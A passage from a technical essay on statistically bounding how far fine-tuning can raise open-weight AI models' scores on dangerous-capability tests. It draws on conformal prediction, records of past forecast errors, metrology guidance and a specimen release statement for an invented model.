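With 19 calibration families, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the developer adds the largest error to the forecast. If the forecast for the new family is 50 and the worst past forecast was 11 points too low, the bound is 61. With 39 calibration families, the position is 38, so the developer can use the second-largest error.

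The method works because the new family's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 errors, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, whatever the shape of the error distribution. A poor forecasting method makes the bound higher but does not invalidate it.

The 95% coverage is an average over many possible sets of families. Wilks's rule required 59 draws because it gives 95% confidence that the particular bound computed covers 95% of outcomes. With 19 draws, that confidence is only 62%. The 95% is also an average over all kinds of new family, so coverage could be much lower for unusual architectures. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage at every value of a continuous feature, such as compute, without either assumptions about the distribution or infinitely wide intervals.

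### Ten families support at most 91%

If the calibration group has fewer than 19 families, the position in step 4 is past the end of the list. With ten families, for example, it is the eleventh error in a list of ten. The only valid 95% bound is then infinite, or 100% on a test where that is the maximum score. The largest of n errors supports a level of at most n/(n + 1).

| Calibration families | Highest level with a finite upper bound |
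|---|---|
| 6 | 86% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 49 | 98% |
| 99 | 99% |

These minimums are for upper bounds. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives a rule under which a two-sided 95% interval needs 39 families. Families used to fit the forecast don't count towards the minimum, so a developer that has 25 families and uses ten for fitting has only 15 left, enough for a 94% bound. Some variants reuse the data, but they need more computing or offer a weaker guarantee.

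A developer can't meet the minimum by counting models instead of families, because models within a family tend to err together and a model from a new family is not exchangeable with them. With fifty models from six families, the largest error supports an 86% bound, not the 98% bound it would support if all fifty models were exchangeable cases.

Lee and colleagues adapt the method to grouped data by giving every family the same total weight. With K calibration families, each gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its models. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which represents the unseen family. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the first one at which the accumulated weight reaches 95%. With 39 families of five models each, for example, every model has a weight of 1/200, so the developer takes the 190th of the 195 errors. Using several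 models per family makes the result less dependent on any one unusual score, but it doesn't change the minimum number of families, because the weight on the infinite error depends only on K.

Dunn and colleagues compare other approaches. A developer can draw one model at random from each family and apply the ordinary method. This is valid, but it discards most of the data and can give a different answer with each draw. Averaging over many draws makes the result more stable but lowers the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 95% set to 90%. In Dunn and colleagues' simulations, actual coverage stayed close to the nominal level.

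They also consider averaging the families' score distributions and using a quantile of the result as the bound. This gives a finite bound even from a single family, which could appeal to a developer with a short record. But the coverage guarantee holds only as the number of families grows without limit, so it doesn't apply with six.

Other methods apply when some members of a new model family have already been measured. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops one that aims for the stated average coverage on another member of that family. It would suit a developer that has fine-tuned small models from the family and does not want to assume normal distributions.

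The random-effects formula can produce a 95% bound from six families only because it assumes the shape of the part of the distribution that six families are too few to reveal. A developer may reasonably make that assumption, but it should then publish the 86% figure beside the 95% bound so that readers can see how much of the stated confidence comes from data.

### Forecasting beyond the largest model

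A new release is often larger than every model used to fit the forecast. Errors measured on models within the old size range are then a poor guide to the error on the new one, because a curve can fit well within that range and still be wrong beyond it. Holding out models at random doesn't reveal this, because the held-out models generally fall between smaller and larger ones in the data.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, instead calibrate on the errors they make when extrapolating from training runs that used less compute to runs that used more. They forecast a model's loss on unseen data, not its test scores. They sort the existing runs by compute, fit their curve to the lowest 40%, predict the others and record the errors. They repeat this with the lowest 45%, 50% and so on up to 85%. They then set a band around a new forecast that leaves out the most extreme 5% of recorded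 errors on each side.

The more familiar bootstrap, which refits the curve to resampled data, would not be enough because it shows how uncertain the curve is but not how far a new result may lie from it. Its interval also shrinks as data accumulate, even if the curve has the wrong shape.

A formula's measured error can depend heavily on which runs are held out to test it. On small language models trained on simple stories, Bryant and Liu's formula had an error of 0.076 on a logarithmic scale (about 8%) when they held out runs at random, and 0.183 (about 20%) when they held out the runs that used the most compute. On some other collections of runs, the high-compute runs were easier to predict, so a fixed rule such as "double the margin for extrapolation" would not work.

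The band is meant to cover 90% of new results, but Bryant and Liu report no measured coverage. In their most demanding test, they forecast seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the runs used to fit the curve. They describe the predictions as close, with tight intervals. But even if all seven results fell inside the band, true coverage could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. There is also less evidence than the number of recorded errors implies, because the most expensive runs are predicted again after each refit and can appear up to ten times.

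A release forecast would need the same procedure with fine-tuned scores in place of loss, and the calibration jumps should be as large as the jump to the new model. Suppose the largest past model used 10²⁵ operations and the new one used 10²⁶. The developer could fit its method to models up to 10²³ and predict those near 10²⁴, then fit up to 10²⁴ and predict those near 10²⁵. These are fair tests of a tenfold jump, but each may contain only two or three families, so the developer will again have far fewer than 19.

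Each of Bryant and Liu's fits also applies to a single type of architecture and training recipe. The bound for a model that is both larger and from a new family needs an allowance for each difference, and the errors from size and family may not be independent. For example, a new architecture might perform about as well as earlier ones at small scale and better only at large scale.

### What reweighting can repair

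The record may include every kind of model expected next year, but in different proportions. Suppose 16 of 20 past families are dense models, which use all their weights for every word, and four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. If a regulator expects half of next year's releases to be mixture-of-experts models, it can count each past mixture-of-experts family 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each dense family 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. This kind of change is called covariate shift, and Lee and colleagues cite an extension of conformal prediction that handles it.

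The correction assumes that the relation between a model's features and its score stays the same. It also reduces the effective sample size from 20 families to about 13. If a developer knows its model is a mixture of experts and wants coverage for that type alone, it has only four relevant families, which support a coverage level of at most 80%.

Other changes are harder to describe as a change in proportions. Barber and colleagues, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), worked out how much coverage a conformal bound can lose when exchangeability fails. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives their guarantee as

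$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}.$$

Z is the sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the distributions of Z and Zⁱ. It is 0 if the swap leaves the distribution unchanged and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. The analyst chooses the weights w_i, between 0 and 1, before seeing the data.

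With 19 equally weighted families and a distance of 0.1 for each (an invented value), the guarantee for a 95% bound falls by 9.5 points to 85.5%. This is the worst case, so actual coverage may be higher. Nobody can measure these distances for language models, so we can't use the formula to calculate a margin. It does show that the past cases that lower the guarantee most are those that are unlike the new one and still have a large weight.

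*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* suggests giving older cases less weight when conditions drift over time. This seems sensible for language models, since a family from 2023 is a poor guide to one from 2026. But discounting old families also lowers the highest level the record can support. Suppose there are 19 past families and the distance grows by 0.02 with each step back. With equal weights, using the largest past error as the bound gives a guarantee of 76%. If each weight is 20% smaller than the next more recent one, the loss from drift shrinks from 19 points to 7.5, but the record supports a level of only about 80% before subtracting that loss. The bound is still the largest past error, and its guarantee falls to 72%. Even with an endless record, weights that shrink by more than 5% per step could never support a finite 95% bound.

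Reweighting cannot help if the record contains no models of the new kind. A developer with the first model of a new architecture has no similar past case to weight more heavily, and the distance may be close to 1 for every past case, which would leave no guarantee. The same is true if the new model's compute is beyond the range of the data.

It also fails when the relation between features and scores changes. If someone invents a better class of fine-tuning recipe after the release, every model may score higher, including models identical to those in the record. The old scores would then be too low for every architecture and level of compute, so no mixture of them would give the right answer.

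Finally, reweighting can correct for biased selection only if the record contains some of the underrepresented cases. A developer whose record consists of public fine-tunes can't give more weight to private fine-tunes by malicious users, because the record contains none of them.

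## How should errors in past forecasts set the margin?

The bounds described so far rest on a statistical model or on the spread of past scores. A developer can also check how far its earlier forecasts missed and add that distance to the next one, without knowing why they missed. The EU's Code of Practice lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a safety margin should account for. Economists, hurricane forecasters and energy analysts have used past errors this way for years.

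### Fields that measure their own mistakes

Policymakers at the US Federal Reserve publish forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates every quarter. Reifschneider and Tulip explain in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) that the ranges around these forecasts come from the errors of six forecasters over the previous 20 years. The six include the policymakers, the Fed's staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two private surveys. For each distance into the future, the method averages the forecasters' root-mean-square errors and extends the range by that amount above and below the current forecast. The range should contain about 70% of outcomes.

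The ranges have performed fairly well. Among the forecasts that policymakers published from late 2007, 72% of the errors for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation fell within them, even though the period includes the financial crisis. Reifschneider and Tulip warn that the data, which end in 2015, contain few independent observations. The ranges are also wide. If policymakers forecast 5% unemployment a few years ahead, an outcome of 3% or 7% would not be surprising given past errors.

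The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show the probable path of a storm's centre. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone encloses a series of circles, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle's radius is 25 nautical miles for a forecast 12 hours ahead and 200 for one five days ahead.

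Five years is a short record, but it suits a field that improves quickly. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that errors in forecasts made one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In 2025, the average Atlantic track error was below the previous five-year average at every lead time, so the cone probably contained more than two-thirds of outcomes. A range based on old errors will be too wide if forecasters are improving, or too narrow if the world is becoming harder to predict.

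PreventionWeb quotes a meteorologist at the National Hurricane Center who says that about a third of hurricanes should leave the forecast cone, but that people were surprised when it happened. Many people read the cone as a boundary that storms don't cross. In 2026 the Center began testing a cone based on the 90th percentile of past forecast errors.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, did the same for the US government's annual energy projections, which go back more than 30 years. They grouped past errors by the number of years ahead and built ranges for 18 quantities, such as the price of natural gas. They tested the ranges on projections from 2003 to 2014, starting with only earlier errors. A bell curve centred on the forecast, with the standard deviation of past errors, was the best of four methods for nine of the 18 quantities.

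The official energy projections came with high and low scenarios, and on average the range between them contained only 14% of the actual values. The government doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios, so it didn't claim they would contain more, but readers naturally treat a high and a low case as rough limits. A developer whose experts write down a "pessimistic case" for fine-tuning would be relying on the same kind of judgement. The energy record suggests checking that judgement against past errors before using it.

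These forecasters have advantages that a developer lacks. The Hurricane Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, a quiet year, and knew the outcome of each within days. It also aims for only two-thirds coverage, while a release bound may need 95% or more. Higher coverage depends more on the highest errors in a record, which are the ones we know least about.

### Keeping a forecast record for open weights

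The same approach for open-weight models would have four steps.

1. On release day, deposit a forecast of the best attainable score somewhere the developer can't edit it. Use only data and methods that exist on that day, and fix the test, the testing software, the budget and the number of attempts.
2. When the model is 6, 12 and 24 months old, record the best score that any fine-tune within the budget has reached.
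3. Subtract the forecast from that score, so that a forecast that was too low gives a positive error.
4. For a new release, sort the errors of earlier releases at the same age, read off a high quantile, and add it to the new forecast.

If f is the frozen forecast for a release and b(h) is the best score recorded at age h, the signed error is e(h) = b(h) − f. The conformal rule described earlier selects one past error as the margin.

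The forecast has to be recorded in advance because hindsight is hard to remove afterwards. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer real past forecasts because they show how forecasters performed under "field conditions", while later reconstructions may use information nobody had at the time. Anyone who now writes down what they would have forecast for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 knows how reinforcement learning changed it a month later. A mechanical rule helps, such as fitting Zhang and colleagues' capability boundary only to models published before each release date, but the researcher still chooses the rule knowing which rules turned out well.

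The fixed ages matter because the best score so far can only rise as a model gets older. If a developer updates its record only when a fine-tune makes the news, it will measure errors at different ages, and the errors will be largest for famous models.

Past releases already provide some of the data. The Open LLM Leaderboard's many fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-3-8B would give a best score for each period. DeepSeek's papers report scores for fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3-Base and several Qwen models under old and new methods. gpt-oss may be the best candidate because OpenAI published scores for its own worst-case fine-tunes at release. Those scores could stand in for a frozen forecast, although OpenAI didn't present them as one. OpenAI would have to rerun the main biology tests on later fine-tunes, since those tests are its own.

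None of the release documents or prediction studies described earlier includes, for each model, a forecast made at release and left unchanged, along with the best fine-tuned score at set times after release. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they checked their boundaries against later models, but that check tested a curve for a whole population of models over three months.

### Nine errors, one of them large

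Suppose a developer has kept such a record for nine releases, with invented errors after one year of −2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 30 points. The forecast for the next model is 47, and experts again put the danger threshold at 60. If the next error is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions relative to these nine, using the k-th smallest error as the margin gives a bound with a confidence level of k/10.

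| Margin | Level it supports | Bound for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 54 |
| 9 | 70% | 56 |
| 12 | 80% | 59 |
| 30 | 90% | 77 |

A 90% bound therefore needs a margin of 30, and no margin from this record can support a 95% bound. The bound of 77 is far above the threshold, so the developer should not release the weights.

Leaving out the error of 30 would overstate the bound's confidence level. That error lies 5.6 standard deviations above the average of the other eight, and there may be a good explanation for why that release was special. Without it, the largest error is 12, the bound falls to 59, and the developer can publish. The developer would also report a level of 8/9, or 89%, because it would be using the largest of eight errors. But nine releases took place, and 12 is the second-largest of their errors, so the correct level for a margin of 12 is 80%.

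The European Central Bank excludes errors larger than two standard deviations when it calculates its ranges, according to Reifschneider and Tulip. That rule would remove the 30 from the nine errors. It makes sense for a range meant to describe ordinary years, since one crisis can distort the average for two decades. But a release margin is meant to cover the case in which somebody finds a much better way to fine-tune the model, so excluding the largest errors would defeat its purpose.

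A fair objection to keeping the 30-point surprise in the record is that doing so may misstate how often such surprises happen. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that using a 20-year record with one financial crisis implicitly assumes a crisis every 20 years, which may be too many or too few. Using the 90% bound similarly assumes a 30-point surprise about once in ten releases, and nine cases are too few to check that frequency. The developer can still state the 80% and 90% bounds together and explain how often it believes such surprises happen and why.

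A bell curve doesn't solve the problem, though it did well for energy forecasts. The nine errors have a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 9.3, so the prediction formula used earlier gives a margin of 21.5 at the 90% level and 26.1 at 95%. Both are smaller than an error that has already occurred. Kaack and colleagues scored their methods on the whole distribution, whereas a release bound depends almost entirely on extreme errors, which they warn a bell curve may understate.

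The developer should change the 30 only if the measurement was faulty. For example, if the winning fine-tune was trained on the test questions, the developer should retest it on new questions and record the new score. The developer should write this rule down before it knows which errors are large, and apply the rule to small errors too.

### Forecasts of AI have mostly been too low

Eight of the nine invented errors are positive, and real ones would probably be mostly positive too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (professional-grade forecasters with strong records in geopolitics) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

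Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most, yet some were still far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September 2026, 62 points above his forecast. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the same date, but models reached 53% a year early. For three of the five formal forecasts he scored, the outcome fell within his interval, and for the other two it was higher. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

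The errors didn't all go one way. Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The direction of the error seems to depend on who makes the forecast, so a developer has reason to keep its own record instead of borrowing someone else's.

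Todd's 62 points are also no guide to the size of a release margin. His forecasts are about the best AI systems at each date, which benefit from new pretraining, while published weights can gain only from better fine-tuning and better ways of running them. But Todd attributes his early misses to placing his estimates about halfway between the old trend and a recent, faster one, and forecasts for published weights can fail in the same way.

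If errors are mostly positive, a symmetric margin makes the upper bound look safer than it is. Suppose the developer ignores the signs of the nine errors and sorts them by size: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 30. The eighth is 12, so a range of 12 points either side of the forecast should contain the next outcome 80% of the time. A reader who assumes that misses fall equally above and below will treat the top of this range as a 90% upper bound. But every large error in this record is positive, so the top of the range is only an 80% upper bound, and the outcome is twice as likely to exceed it as the reader thinks.

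Some forecasts can err only by being too low. If a developer uses its own best fine-tuned score as the forecast, the best attainable score cannot be lower (apart from luck in measurement), so the true error can only be zero or positive. The lower half of a symmetric range around that forecast would cover outcomes that can't happen.

Kaack and colleagues found that correcting energy forecasts for the lean in past ones usually made them worse, because past errors in one direction didn't predict future ones. Reifschneider and Tulip likewise treat economic forecasts as unbiased because forecasters learn. Todd also reports learning, with more accurate forecasts after 2025. These are good reasons for a developer not to raise its central forecast to correct for the lean, but much weaker reasons to leave the lean out of an upper bound. A developer that keeps the lean in its margin will state bounds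 that are somewhat too high if the lean disappears, while one that removes it will publish models it should have withheld if the lean persists. The developer can keep the lean in by calculating the margin from signed errors without first subtracting their average.

Todd also mentions that he mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, though on a steady trend it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%. Kaack and colleagues had a similar problem with prices and used the logarithm of the error. For test scores, a developer could record errors in log-odds, the transformation that BenchPress uses. If the forecast was 40% and the result was 70%, the error is 1.25 on that scale. Adding this to a forecast of 47% gives a bound of 76%, close to the 77% from adding 30 points. Adding it to a forecast of 80% gives 93%, whereas adding 30 points would give an impossible 110%. Adding it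 to a forecast of 5% gives only 16%, which may be too low for tests on which scores stay near zero until fine-tuning teaches a model to use its tools.

### What distorts the record

Public fine-tunes leave out private misuse and mostly aim at other skills, so the best published score understates the best attainable one. Every recorded error is therefore too small, and so is the margin. If the true best scores were 5 points above the recorded ones, the margin of 30 should have been 35. An unpopular model can also have a small error because few people tried to improve it, so the record should include the number of serious attempts.

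A developer can reduce this problem by fine-tuning its old models itself. When a model is a year old, the developer could spend a fixed budget fine-tuning it for the skill the bound concerns, using the best current methods, and record the result if it beats the public ones. This would still give a lower bound on the best attainable score, but a much tighter one than a leaderboard designed for other purposes.

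Contamination raises recorded scores, which can make the margin larger or smaller. If test questions leaked into pretraining, the model's score at release and the forecast based on it are both too high. Later fine-tuning then seems to add little, and the recorded error is too small for a model whose starting score is clean. People can also use contamination as an excuse to dismiss real surprises. Contamination and missing private fine-tunes won't necessarily cancel out, so the developer has to deal with each separately.

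Errors tend to grow as forecasts look further ahead, but the rate varies. Reifschneider and Tulip found that inflation errors level off at about 1 percentage point after a year, while unemployment errors keep growing. The radius of the Atlantic hurricane cone is 1.6 times as large at two days as at one, and 2.2 times as large at four days as at two. A developer with only one-year errors therefore has no standard factor for turning them into a two-year margin. On the nine-error record, the margin would rise from 30 to 42 if errors grew with the square root of time, and to 60 if they grew in proportion to time.

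Longer records of forecast errors will take years to accumulate. Two-year results for gpt-oss will not exist until August 2027. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, so none of these model families can have a five-year error before 2028. Even in the energy data, Kaack and colleagues had 31 errors for projections up to three years ahead but only one for 21 years ahead.

A single surprise can also cause errors in the forecasts for many releases. When reinforcement learning on checkable answers became public in January 2025, it raised the attainable mathematics scores of many models at once, so the forecasts made shortly before were all too low. The errors of the Fed's six economic forecasters have correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, so their six records contain little more information than one. If the errors of nine releases had a correlation of even 0.5, they would provide about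 as much information about the average error as two independent releases. A developer can check for this dependence by grouping releases by half-year and seeing whether the large errors fall in the same groups.

The record is biased because it includes only released models. Among models of equal true potential, those with forecasts that are too low are more likely to pass the threshold and be released. Errors for released models will therefore be larger on average than errors for all candidates. These larger errors are appropriate for setting the next release's margin, provided the developer selects that model in the same way. If the developer relaxes its threshold, the past errors no longer reflect how the next model was selected.

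### Adjusting the margin after each miss

A margin can be wrong because the past was a poor guide, and a developer will want to correct it as results arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a simple rule for this. Let α be the share of misses the forecaster can accept, and α_t the share it aims for at step t. After each outcome, it updates

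$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the bound and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the step. A miss lowers α_t, so the next bound is more cautious. Each success raises it slightly. With α = 0.1 and the value of γ used in their experiments, 0.005, a miss lowers the target from 10% to 9.55%, and nine successes bring it back.

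One test of the rule used daily stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. Ranges with a fixed α failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce, and the rule worked well for all 12 stocks tested.

Its guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, and so survives even a new class of fine-tuning recipe. Let m_T be the share of misses in the first T steps. If the starting target α₁ is at most one half, then

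$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}\right).$$

This limits only the average over the whole sequence and guarantees nothing about any particular bound, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee. It is also uninformative for short sequences. With α and α₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the right-hand side is about 20 after nine releases, although a difference between two shares can never exceed 1. It would fall to 0.05 only after 3,620 releases. Daily stock forecasts reach that number in about 14 years, but no developer will release that many models.

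A larger step gives the guarantee after fewer releases but makes the bounds erratic. With γ at 0.1, the developer needs 200 releases for the same accuracy, but one miss cuts the target miss rate from 10% to 1%, and a 99% bound requires at least 99 past errors. If the developer had nine errors on record before the miss and still reads its margins from the ranking, its next six bounds would all be 100%. Those bounds would be useless, but they would improve the long-run average because they can't fail.

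It also matters how soon a forecaster learns of an error. A trader learns of a miss the next day, and the Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours. A developer that states two-year bounds and releases a model every six months will have published three more models before it learns the final result for the first. If all four forecasts failed to account for the same new method, the correction would come too late for all of them. Checking results at six months would give an earlier warning. So would a record shared between developers, because one company's miss could then raise the others' margins before their next releases, though neither measure would reduce the capability of weights already released.

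## What would a complete release statement say?

Outsiders can hold a developer to its forecast and margin only if the developer states exactly what the numbers mean. The table shows an example statement for an invented model, Larch-1. All the numbers are illustrative, and the danger threshold is again 60.

| Line | Entry for Larch-1 |
|---|---|
| Model | The final weights of 1 March 2027, without the filters used on the developer's servers |
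| Test and threshold | 600 unpublished questions on finding faults in laboratory procedures, with one answer per question; outside experts set the danger threshold at 60% |
| Measured scores | 31% before further training; 46% for the developer's best fine-tune, retested on new questions |
| Recipes covered | Supervised fine-tuning, including on the outputs of any model public on 1 March 2027; reinforcement learning on checkable answers; use of web search and code tools |
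| Budget | $1 million in total, for up to 100 attempts |
| Period | 1 March 2027 to 1 March 2029 |
| Forecast | 50% for the best attainable score within these limits |
| Upper bound | 64%, with a probability of 95% |
| What the bound assumes | The forecast does not lean low; errors from test questions, recipes and model families are independent and follow a bell curve |
| What it excludes | New classes of recipe, stronger models to learn from, larger budgets, and training on the test questions |
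| Chance that an excluded method breaks it | 20%, in the judgement of outside experts |
| What would show it wrong | A fine-tune within these limits that scores above 64% on a retest with new questions |
| Comparison | 3 points above the forecast for the strongest public model, and 15 above that for the strongest model public on 1 January 2026 |
| Decision | No publication yet, because the bound exceeds the threshold; customers may fine-tune the model on the developer's servers; new decision after tests on smaller models of the same family |

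The first line identifies the exact weights because changes late in training can alter what a model can do. OpenAI ran its worst-case study on a near-final version of gpt-oss, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes as similar in capability to the released one. That is probably true, but a complete statement would support it by repeating a few of the tests on the released version. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

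Listing the measured scores beside the forecast shows readers how much of the bound is based on evidence. The developer of Larch-1 has demonstrated 46 of the 64 points in its bound. Another 4 are the developer's estimate of how much better outsiders will do, and the remaining 14 are margin.

Stating what result would show the bound wrong is a good check on the rest of the release statement, because it requires the developer to specify the test, the budget, the number of answers per question and the end date. If any of these is missing, the developer can dismiss a later result as outside the claim.

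The 95% figure excludes the 20% chance of a successful new method. Wherever the developer prints the 95%, it should also print the 76% calculated earlier for all methods.

### Combining three errors into one margin

The margin for Larch-1 comes from three standard deviations: 2 points for test questions, 5 for recipes and 6 for families. (A score near 50% on 600 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.) If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is

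$$\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2 + 6^2} = \sqrt{65} \approx 8.06.$$

The 95% bound is 50 + 1.645 × 8.06, or about 63.3, which the developer rounds up to 64. It could instead calculate a 95% margin for each error and add the three margins. That gives 3.3 + 8.2 + 9.9 = 21.4 points and a bound of 71.4.

Adding the margins is right if the errors always rise and fall together. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology gives an example in its guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008). A laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same 1,000-ohm standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. When the resistors are connected in series, their total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohm.

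If the errors for Larch-1 are independent, the bound of 71.4 holds with 99.6% probability. A developer may want that much caution, but should then state the level as 99.6%, not 95%.

The truth probably lies between the two cases. A family that responds unusually well to training may gain most from an unusually good recipe, so the two errors could be correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between them adds 2 × 0.5 × 5 × 6 = 30 to the variance and raises the bound to 66.0.

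The largest errors account for most of the total. Removing the error from test questions would lower the bound by only 0.4 points, whereas halving the error from families would lower it by 3.1. The developer would therefore lower the bound much more by fine-tuning smaller models of the same family than by writing a longer test.

Sometimes an expert can give only limits, such as "the testing software could move the score by up to 5 points either way". JCGM recommends treating every value within such limits as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 5/√3, or 2.9 points. Including this as a fourth independent error raises the bound for Larch-1 from 63.3 to 64.1, whereas adding the full 5 points would raise it to 68.3.

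### Counting each error once

The total should include an allowance for an error only if the measured spread doesn't already contain it. Suppose the developer estimated the 5 points for recipes by giving each recipe a different set of 600 questions. Chance differences between the question sets would then account for part of the 5 points, and the recipes themselves would differ by √(25 − 4), or about 4.6 points. Counting the question error again adds only 0.4 points to the bound here, but double-counting a larger error can add far more.

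Adding a margin from past forecast errors to a margin built from parts double-counts, because each past error already reflects lucky questions, surprising recipes and unfamiliar families. In the invented record of nine releases, an error of 12 points supports an 80% bound, which would be 62 for Larch-1. Adding the 13.3 points from the three parts as well would raise the bound to 75.3, which has no clear probability attached.

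Chemists also have both methods. *Measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2019), from Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, describes a "modelling approach" in which analysts estimate each component of the error and combine the estimates. Eurachem's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* starts instead from how much a laboratory's own results vary and how much of a known quantity its method recovers.

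A developer that can use both methods should compare them at the same confidence level. At 90%, the three parts give Larch-1 a bound of 60.3, while the largest of the nine past errors gives 80. A gap that large suggests that the parts leave something out, such as a tendency to forecast too low or the arrival of new classes of recipe. The developer should base its bound on the record of past errors and use the parts to decide what to test next. Nine past errors are too few to support a 95% bound, so a developer that wants one has to rely on the parts and should report the 90% bound of 80 beside it.

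If a new model differs from every model in the record, for instance by being ten times larger, an extra allowance for that difference is justified because the past errors don't reflect it.

### Comparing a model with what is already public

Developers often avoid stating an absolute bound and say instead that a model adds little to those already public. Such a claim can be more precise, because some errors affect both models and cancel out. If the two forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the difference between the models has a standard deviation of

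$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the forecast for each model has a standard deviation of 8 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. With no correlation it is 11.3 points, which is larger than the 8 points for either model alone. When the two standard deviations are equal, the comparison is more precise than the absolute forecast only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

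Larch-1 would not reach that level in a comparison with a model from an unrelated family. Errors from questions and recipes account for only 29 of the 65 points of variance, so even if they were identical for both models, the correlation would be 0.45. The difference would have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, slightly more than the 8.06 for Larch-1 alone. A correlation of 0.9 is plausible if the two models are closely related, or if the developer has fine-tuned both with the same recipes and so knows how each family responds. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so it gave up much of this advantage when comparing it with other open-weight models.

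The best argument for a relative claim is that keeping a new model private prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one. OpenAI gave such comparisons more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights. But equal scores don't make two models equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that one may be easier to fine-tune or less prone to making things up. Thinking Machines called a finding of no new capability "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful capability easier to use.

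A series of releases can also end in a dangerous model even if the developer accurately describes each one relative to the last. Suppose the strongest public model at the start of 2026 had a forecast of 35, and each of the next five releases was 3 points above the one before. Larch-1 is the fifth, with a forecast of 50. If each difference has a standard deviation of 3.6, every step is less than one standard deviation, so the developer can truthfully call it "within noise". But the five steps add up to 15 points, and four more would take the forecast past the threshold of 60.

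OpenAI and Bengio and colleagues both warn about this, and Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A simple safeguard is to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest public model. In the specimen, the 15 points appear beside the 3, so readers don't have to reconstruct the series.

The absolute bound should normally determine whether a developer releases a model's weights. But if public models have already crossed the threshold, withholding one more may do little good, and the developer should give that as its reason for release. Otherwise, a statement that the model "adds no material risk" can lead readers to think the total risk is still acceptable.

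### When the bound crosses the threshold

Engineers who check products against a limit write down in advance how they will treat uncertainty. JCGM's (2012) guidance on conformity assessment calls this a decision rule. The simplest rule accepts a product if its measured value is within the limit. Close to the limit, that rule is wrong up to half the time. A stricter rule leaves a gap, called a guard band, between the limit and the highest value the engineers will accept. If the gap is two standard deviations and errors follow a bell curve, at most 2.3% of accepted products would have a true value beyond the limit.

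The release margin is a guard band, a gap between the forecast and the threshold that allows for forecast error. Larch-1's forecast score is 50 and the threshold is 60, but the best attainable score has about an 11% chance of exceeding 60. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the forecast could be no higher than 46.7. Requiring a gap of two standard deviations would lower that maximum to 43.9.

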